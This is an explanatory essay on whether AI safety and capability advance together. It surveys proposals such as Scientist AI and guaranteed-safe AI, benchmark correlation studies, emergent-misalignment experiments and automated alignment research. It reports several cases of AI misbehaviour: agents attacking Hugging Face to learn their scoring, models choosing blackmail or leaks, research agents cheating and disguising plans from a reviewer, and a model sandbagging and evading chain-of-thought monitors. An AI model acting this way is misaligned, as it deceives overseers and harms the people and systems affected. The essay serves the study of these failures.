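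The acceleration could instead stall. Suppose that half of a company's training compute goes on a process that AI systems can improve easily and half on one they can't improve. Making the first process 100 times more efficient would only roughly double overall efficiency, and further gains there would add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that stalls like this a growth spurt. They think AI will help most with work that is easy to verify, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. Alignment research may benefit even later, because a model that has only learned to look well behaved can pass many of the tests that a well-behaved model would pass.

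## Whether safety and capability are one research problem

If AI mainly speeds up work that is easy to check, alignment research may fall further behind capability research. How much that matters depends on how safety and capability are related. Sutskever hopes that a better way of learning would make AI safer as well as more capable. Anthropic argues that safety researchers need the most capable models to make progress. Others warn that AI can become more capable without becoming safer. Some would replace today's systems with designs that developers can show to be safe before switching them on.

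### Safety and capabilities in tandem

*Superintelligence is within reach*, the statement that launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, promises to approach safety and capabilities "in tandem". The founders expected both to need scientific breakthroughs. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but they didn't explain how anyone would know it was ahead. Comparing the two requires a separate measure of each, so even the founders didn't quite treat them as one problem.

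Sutskever came closer to that view in November 2025. He told Patel that alignment is difficult partly because an AI's ability to learn and pursue human values is fragile. He asked whether both weaknesses are examples of unreliable generalisation. If they are, a system that learned to drive as quickly and reliably as a teenager might learn values just as reliably. Sutskever said nobody can yet tell what much better generalisation would do.

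In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist similarly calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment (Pachocki, 2026). He separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what someone asks, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on sound principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. He thinks that value alignment matters more in the long run, and that both main ways of training for it generalise unreliably.

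Developers can reward good behaviour during RL, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average but depends on whether training covered similar situations. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. Developers can also encourage a model to build on the good conduct it has read about in pre-training. But Pachocki warns that if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

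A learner that generalises better might not fix this, because feedback from people is imperfect. Suppose graders mark a model's work on 10,000 tasks, and on 100 of them they prefer a bad answer that looks good. A model that always tries to do good work gets 9,900 tasks marked right, while one that tries to please the graders can get all 10,000 because it learns their mistakes too. A weak learner may never learn those mistakes, but an excellent one probably would, and training would then favour trying to please the graders over trying to do good work.

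Sutskever could reply that people also grow up with flawed feedback, and most don't become pure flatterers. But his own account of people suggests that this takes more than good learning, because evolution gave them desires about abstract things, such as being in good standing with others. He can see how genes might make people want food that smells good, because smell is a chemical signal. No sense organ detects social standing, though, so the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information.

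He considered whether evolution instills lasting desires by rewarding activity at a fixed place in the brain, but rejected the idea because children who have had half their brain removed still develop all the usual regions in the other half. He said he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution instills these desires. If doing so requires a separate mechanism, discovering how people learn so efficiently would solve only part of alignment.

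### An AI that cares for sentient life

Sutskever also wants companies to make the first superintelligent systems reliably care about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. He thinks this may be easier than making AI care about people alone, because the AI will be sentient itself. People model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, since that is the most efficient way, and he thinks this produces empathy, including empathy for animals. An AI might come to care about other beings for the same reason.

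That argument has two weak steps. Nobody knows whether such an AI would feel anything, and a good model of someone else's feelings doesn't necessarily lead to kindness, since a con artist needs one too. Sutskever acknowledged that some people may find human empathy for animals too limited to be reassuring.

Patel raised a different problem. There may eventually be trillions or quadrillions of AIs. With 8 trillion AIs and 8 billion people, people would make up about 0.1% of the combined population. If the AIs were sentient, an AI that cared equally about all sentient beings could reasonably put the interests of other AIs first, which would be a strange result for anyone who wanted people to stay in control.

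Sutskever agreed that caring for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but he still thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider when they reach that point. He also worried about what a sufficiently powerful system might do if it pursued even a sensible aim single-mindedly. He said the answer might be to avoid building an RL agent in the usual sense. People pursue one reward until they tire of it and then pursue another, which keeps them from taking any single aim too far.

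Sutskever thought that capping the power of the most powerful superintelligence would help a great deal, though he wasn't sure how to do it. A cap would be much less necessary if better generalisation were enough to make AI safe, so he doesn't seem to rely completely on his own argument.

### Safety research on the largest models

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) makes the best-known case for doing safety research on frontier models. It argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, in which case researchers couldn't study them in small models. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, so it has to understand those principles.

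Pachocki's account of OpenAI's work supports this. He says its progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely intertwined with general progress, and gives two examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was both a safety method and the key to making early AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's reasoning for signs that it plans to do something wrong, became possible only once OpenAI had models that reason at length in writing. Developers reward the outcome but neither reward nor penalise the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

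The usual objection to this kind of safety research is that it intensifies competition between AI companies. Learning from human feedback turned a text predictor into a product people would pay for, and ChatGPT's success then drew other companies into the market. A laboratory that builds frontier models for the sake of safety also needs revenue to build the next one. The Decoder similarly noted that OpenAI's plan to learn about safety from the systems it has already released "aligns well with their commercial strategy".

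Anthropic recognised this danger in the same document, but answered that if cautious developers stay well behind, only less cautious ones will know how the most capable systems behave. That is a good reason for safety researchers to study frontier models, but they don't all have to work for companies that are training the next one. Amodei and Altman have both supported giving independent evaluators access to their companies' systems. Evaluators could use that access to look for dangerous behaviour, although they couldn't test a new training method without the means to train a large model.

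Experiments on the latest models also provide limited evidence about the next ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* warns against assuming "alignment by default" and describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for future systems. A company can take that as a reason to keep experimenting with each new generation, but it also means a successful experiment doesn't show that a much more capable model is safe to build.

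### Capability without better goals

People who see safety as a separate problem often start from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a mind could be very good at working out how to achieve things without wanting good things.

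The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones training will produce. A model that learns from human writing might usually end up with goals that people would recognise, even if a different process could create an equally intelligent mind that cared only about making paperclips. The thesis therefore shows that developers can't count on intelligence alone to make a system safe, but not how likely they are to fail.

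In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) splits the risk into two questions, whether AI agents will become powerful enough to take control from humanity and whether they would be motivated to do it. He wants people to judge the second question assuming the answer to the first is yes. Someone who finds superintelligence far-fetched may still agree that, if it existed, relying on its good intentions would be frightening. He adds that motivation isn't developers' only protection, because they can restrict what an AI can do and monitor what it does.

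Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a reason to expect an AI's motivation to lag behind its abilities. In a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicted a "sharp left turn". At some point an AI's abilities would begin to generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and biotechnology, but the methods that had kept it well behaved would not generalise with them.

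Soares thinks experience corrects poor reasoning but not poor values. An engineer with a false belief about steel will find that bridges fall down, whatever the engineer wants from them, so capable minds all tend towards the same true beliefs. But a bridge built for a bad purpose stands up just as well as one built for a good purpose. He also points to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but once people became intelligent enough, they invented contraception.

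Quintin Pope disputed the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a 2023 essay. He argued that human abilities grew rapidly because people began to pass on what they learned during their lives, while evolution could change people only over many generations. AI developers, by contrast, train a model's behaviour directly, and can test and retrain it before its abilities have changed much.

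Pope's reply is convincing about evolution but does not refute the argument about correction. Developers can supply the missing correction themselves only while they can recognise bad behaviour. That becomes harder when a system does work they can't judge, and harder still if it knows when they are watching. Soares's prediction also assumes that abilities will jump suddenly. If they grow gradually, developers will have more chances to notice that their methods are failing, though competition may leave them little time to respond.

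In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, also from 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika advised researchers to prefer projects that improve safety relative to capability, because safety research often makes models more capable in general. Suppose one method makes a model catch 10% more dangerous requests and leaves its other abilities unchanged, while another makes it catch 15% more because the whole model has become more intelligent. Hendrycks and Mazeika would favour the first. Developers were going to make models more intelligent anyway, so the second method adds little to what would have happened without safety researchers.

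This advice makes sense if safety needs deliberate effort. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) starts from the claim that safety "will not be solved on its own", which its author expects some readers to find obvious and others obviously false. But the advice is hard to apply because researchers can't always predict which methods will matter. Anyone who had followed it strictly might have avoided learning from human feedback, which made models much more useful and is still part of how developers make them behave. The advice also doesn't suit Sutskever's programme, because if he finds a way to make AI generalise as well as people, it will raise capability enormously, and its effect on safety will be clear only later.

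### Systems that are safe by construction

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to avoid giving AI goals at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with no lasting aims of its own. One part of the system would generate theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. It would answer with probabilities and keep considering several theories when the evidence doesn't decide between them.

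One use for it would be to check what other AI systems propose to do. The chance that an action causes harm is

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose that an agent wants to restart a hospital's server. The most likely theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the server is idle and that a restart has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The other theory is that patient monitors depend on the server and that the chance of harm is 20%. Together they give 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the hospital tolerates a risk of 1%, the Scientist AI blocks the restart. A system that trusted only its best theory would have allowed it.

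Bengio and his colleagues also expect this system to become safer with more compute, because its estimates would get closer to the correct probabilities. Their proposal is therefore very different from a call to stop scaling. The difficulty is getting a large network to learn those probabilities.

Even if they succeed, people could turn the Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that queries it for the action most likely to earn money and then takes that action. Customers would have a strong incentive to do this, since an AI that does a job is worth more to them than one that describes how to do it. Sutton would probably object that a system without goals can't learn from the consequences of its actions and so will never become very intelligent. If he is right, the Scientist AI would be safe mainly because it wasn't very capable.

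Another proposal keeps agents but demands proof that they will behave. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, described it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
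- A **verifier** provides a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or that its chance of failing to do so is below some limit. Others can check the proof.

For an AI that controls the traffic lights at a junction, the specification might be that two crossing streams of cars never get a green light at the same time. The world model needs little more than a description of the lights and their wiring, and a computer could probably prove that the specification holds. Specifying that an AI must not harm people is far harder, because the world model would need to cover people's bodies, relationships and institutions.

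The reliability of a proof also depends on the accuracy of the world model behind it. If the proof shows that the chance of failure is below 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important, the total risk could be about 5%. That risk may be acceptable for a traffic light, but not for a system that could take control from humanity.

The mathematical results of 2026 make the verifier look more feasible than it did two years earlier, since AI can now write proofs millions of lines long. They help less with the other two parts. There is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI to be safe, whereas mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it.

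Both designs would also require a major change in how developers work. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building superintelligence, accepts that people could in principle build AI with guaranteed limits on its behaviour. But it says that systems built with current methods are unpredictable, because a network trained to predict text has to learn abilities that nobody chose to give it. Guaranteed safety therefore requires something closer to a new way of building AI than to a safer version of a language model.

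### When scaling works too well

Scaling could be enough for capability but not for safety. Pachocki holds roughly this view. He thinks computing power drives progress in AI, and he sees new algorithms largely as discoveries researchers make along the way. He expects current progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. But he says there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

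Without a theory, OpenAI has to test whether its alignment methods work, and its main tool is chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki reports that this tool is getting less reliable, for three reasons. First, models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which also puts some pressure on the reasoning. Second, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pre-training lets them do more without writing any reasoning down, so a monitor has less to read.

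The effect of better pre-training is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that safety and capability advance together. Reasoning models made monitoring possible, but scaling is now making it less useful. Pachocki hopes to restore its usefulness partly by monitoring the network's internal activity directly. Until such methods work, he wants companies to scale only as fast as their confidence in safety allows. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at full speed for much longer.

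Pachocki would turn the companies' voluntary safety policies into widely mandated requirements, enforced by independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that societies will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems against other AI, and perhaps to guard against engineered diseases. This is a serious argument, but it only works if that AI is in fact aligned. He warns that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

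OpenAI's plans are in tension with Pachocki's warning. The company is directing its research towards automated AI research because he thinks there is no other way to stay at the frontier. Alongside his essay, OpenAI announced that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since records began in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki hopes to use the same automation for alignment. But in his November post for OpenAI, he wrote that AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

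### Limits on how far AI exceeds people

In a post for OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed addressing this concern with shared limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the AI.

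Altman and Brockman want limits even for a perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Their position goes further than Pachocki's case for waiting. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to make unlimited scaling safe, however well the solution generalised. In a post on X reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman acknowledged that society would have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be.

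They had made an earlier version of the proposal with Sutskever in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), which suggested an agreement to limit how much frontier AI could improve each year. Such a limit would give people time to adapt, but AI could still reach any level eventually. The new proposal would stop progress at each threshold until developers met the conditions for continuing.

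OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity has an advantage over limits on compute because it also reflects better training methods, and thezvi quotes METR staff who support it for that reason. But it is a poor measure of how an AI compares with people. By the estimates Branwen used, models may already have matched people at predicting text in 2020, when nobody would have called them superintelligent.

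It also leaves out what developers add after pre-training. A limit set between the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, the later model and the better reasoner. Nobody knows in advance which abilities a model with a given score will have, so any limit would be a precaution against unknown dangers.

Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a shared limit even if they predicted text no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would still need to agree on a secret test text that none of them had used in training.

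PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers perplexity scores hard to compare, and that Google DeepMind researchers note that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. These objections make perplexity unsuitable as the only limit. It could still be a useful warning that a new model differs enough to need more testing before anyone relies on it.

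Companies have already shown they can slow down on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. However, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

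A shared standard would reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to wait, but it needs an agreed limit and a way to enforce it. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

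## What experiments show about safety as models grow more capable

If safety and capability are one research problem, models should become safer as they become more capable, with little work specifically on safety. If they are separate problems, safety may lag behind capability or even decline unless developers work on it directly. Researchers have tested this by comparing existing models and by changing how a model is trained to see what else changes.

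### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues made an early large comparison in *Safetywashing* (2024), their term for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks, who was on the team, had already advised researchers to prefer work that improves safety relative to capability.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning:

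capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's result on one test, in standard deviations above or below the average model, and each w is that test's weight. A standard method, principal component analysis, chooses the weights so that the scores differ as much as possible between models, with the constraint that the squares of the weights add up to 1. This one score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results, because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

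The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and zero means no relation. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | ETHICS | 82% |
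| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally, for instance in loan decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not seeking power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −46% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
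| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 82%. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close to being capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

Ren and colleagues take a high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability as a sign that the benchmark mostly measures capability. Someone who sees safety and capability as a single research problem could answer that capability is making the models safer, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in that respect. The correlations fit both views. Under either view, Ren and colleagues' advice holds that safety researchers should work on other problems, because scaling will probably fix these.

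The negative correlations are harder to reconcile with a single problem. The one for WMDP was inevitable, because that benchmark counts knowledge itself as dangerous. More capable models were also more sycophantic, which was not inevitable. This correlation was almost as strong in base models, which had no training on human feedback, so rewards for flattery can't fully explain it. Ren and colleagues suggest that capability may matter more for knowing what is right than for doing it, though they warn against relying on that distinction without measurements.

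The formula behind a benchmark can also let capability in unnoticed. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right with probability p, it equals

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model with 60% confidence in its answers that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model with 80% confidence that is right 90% of the time is miscalibrated, yet it gets a better score of 0.10 because it answers more questions correctly. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term.

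### The same question for newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison across 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. This held for the 26 models released after October 2024 as well as for the older ones.

A model's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, can depend on how well it reasons as well as how biased it is. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, but Desai and colleagues found that it correlated more closely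 with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

Benchmarks graded by an AI model also tended to agree with each other, even when they were meant to measure different things. The scoring method can therefore affect a test's results more than its subject does. This weakens any conclusion drawn from safety scores, including that safety is a separate problem.

Tests of agents come closer to measuring the conduct that matters for superintelligence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with how they acted. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, the more knowledgeable ones tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Individual models varied widely. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85%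 of decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. When the blackmail and leaking comparison was extended to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but the data couldn't show whether the change was real.

A small sample had already misled the same team once. Two of the safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other when the team had data from seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

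The study's comparison of developers is more informative. Models with similar knowledge scores behaved quite differently depending on which company made them. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability, though the study can't show which choices matter, and the knowledge tests may have missed differences in the models' skill as agents.

Other results support the same conclusion. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability and their tendency to act safely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmark developers have reported more misconduct in more capable models, and agents that take actions they recognise as unsafe. The survey did not independently check these reports. Overall, the evidence on conduct suggests that capability and safety are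 separate problems, but it does not support the stronger claim that capability makes models behave worse.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how training produces good or bad conduct, which comparisons of finished models don't show. They first reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw.

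Afterwards the model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, as intended. According to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, it also gave harmful or malicious answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When the team asked the model for its philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

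In two control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material, such as examples for a security course. Since training on nearly identical code was harmless when the request gave a good reason for it, the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind the answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

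Members of the same group had seen a milder version of this before. They trained models on examples that showed people choosing gambles over guaranteed money but didn't use words like "risk". Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that when they asked one of the models to describe how it made decisions, it called itself "bold" and "risk-seeking".

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced broad misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. Training on good advice about the same subjects didn't cause it. Reinforcement learning also produced it, even though the only training signal was a score that rewarded wrong answers. The team inferred that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

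To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which people can interpret. They found which features became more active after the bad training, then tested whether those features caused the behaviour:

h(new) = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer, v is the direction that corresponds to a feature, and α is how far the researchers shift h in that direction. For a feature they named "toxic persona", a positive α made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while a negative α suppressed the bad behaviour in models that had gone through the bad training.

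*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested a small set of directions in a model's activity that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

A plausible explanation is that training favours whichever change most quickly improves the model's fit to the training answers. A model trained on a lot of fiction already represents malicious characters, so it can fit thousands of bad answers by making such a character more active instead of learning each flaw separately. Reusing existing representations in this way also helps a model learn a useful skill from a few examples, so the result suggests that values and skills generalise through shared mechanisms.

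Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on questions and answers based on those documents reliably caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves didn't do so reliably. The model's own role in the examples therefore seems to matter more than their subject.

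Shared machinery supports part of Sutskever's argument, but it doesn't show that better generalisation will make AI safer. The models in these experiments generalised very well from bad training, so a small flaw in how a developer rewards answers could cause harm far beyond the tasks where it occurs. Real flaws may have narrower effects than artificial ones, however. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a model in a way that let it cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

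Good behaviour can also generalise from a few examples. After the insecure-code training, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment that the OpenAI team could measure. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers, so a model may pass ordinary tests and still misbehave. Emergent misalignment fits both views of the research problem. The way models generalise affects their values as well as their skills, but developers still have to make sure that models learn the right values.

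### AI systems as alignment researchers

More capable models could also improve safety indirectly, by doing more of the safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks, and a small open model for each.

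Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then tested the model on several benchmarks whose questions the agents never saw. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model, and the program rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability on three standard tests.

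For each benchmark, the program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

An improvement from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which penalises a poor result on any one of them. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 26%, although the ordinary average is 42%.

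For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in most conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

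Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods got scores that varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The agents were much cheaper, though, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

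The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods in the final results came from a detected case of cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it for cheating, so it may have missed tricks that a different model would have detected.

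In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This setup is closer to what companies would need if they relied on each model to help align its successor. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, while the released model scored 72%. But the test covered only the ten chosen failures, and Sonnet had used the same kind of audit to guide its work.

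Supporters of either view of the research problem can cite these results. The agents improved safety while general ability stayed about the same, so developers can change one without the other. But it took a very capable model to find the methods. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to failures nobody knows how to measure, and they didn't test whether the gains persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also worry that some failures will appear only when an agent works for days, which would give alignment researchers slower feedback than capability researchers get.

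### Better behaviour, less readable reasoning

Alignment is hard to measure outside such experiments, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Less capable agents with the same aim might have failed and so done no harm. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, tightened security and strengthened its alignment training.

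In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope and harder to jailbreak. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI credits improvements to its alignment work, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. If that is right, greater capability alone doesn't explain the gains.

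Astra also fits Pachocki's account of why reasoning is getting harder to monitor. It had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being noticed, and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve mathematics problems, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour, without writing down any reasoning. Transformer reported that this was about ten times better than Sol.

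That makes the drop in flags harder to interpret, because a flag appears only when a model misbehaves and the monitor notices. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 cases for Sol but only 40 for Astra, the flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. At least some of the improvement seems real, because OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it told the model to evade, and Astra also did better on other alignment tests. But the size of the improvement is less certain than the flag counts suggest.

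A lower rate of misbehaviour also doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. If Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol but people give it four times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles. Each incident could do more damage, since Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The better alignment scores are good news, but the loss of readable reasoning supports the view that safety needs separate work.

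Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It may have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have judged it by the stricter standards it adopted after the Hugging Face attack. Either way, the next version wasn't safe to release, even though it came from a family of models that OpenAI considered better aligned.

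## Safe Superintelligence Inc. and the plan to build one product

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up revenue while its competitors kept selling their models. Sutskever founded SSI partly to avoid such trade-offs. SSI originally planned to do research and sell nothing until it could build superintelligence.

### One goal and one product

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced SSI the next month. Fortune (2024) reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple.

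A short statement on SSI's website promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders called the company a "straight-shot" lab, meaning it would build superintelligence without selling weaker systems along the way. They expected this to spare them product cycles and most management work, and to protect safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. They wanted a small team based in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

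Most AI companies pay for the next model partly by selling the current one. They have to keep up with competitors' releases, and a few months spent on safety can cost them customers. SSI lives on its investors' money, so a delay costs it little until that money runs low. Sutskever wanted to avoid what he called a "competitive rat race", a phrase quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

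The plan depends on finding investors who will pay for years of research without revenue. The founders said their investors were aligned with the goal but didn't publish the terms. When Patel asked in November 2025 how SSI would make money, Sutskever said it was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

### How far $3 billion goes

SSI had raised $3 billion by then, much less than the leading companies. In the same interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that the gap in research compute was far smaller than the gap in funds, because his rivals set aside much of their compute for serving users. They also need engineers and salespeople for their products, and their researchers spend much of their time on product features. The companies then divide what remains for research among many projects, such as models for different kinds of media.

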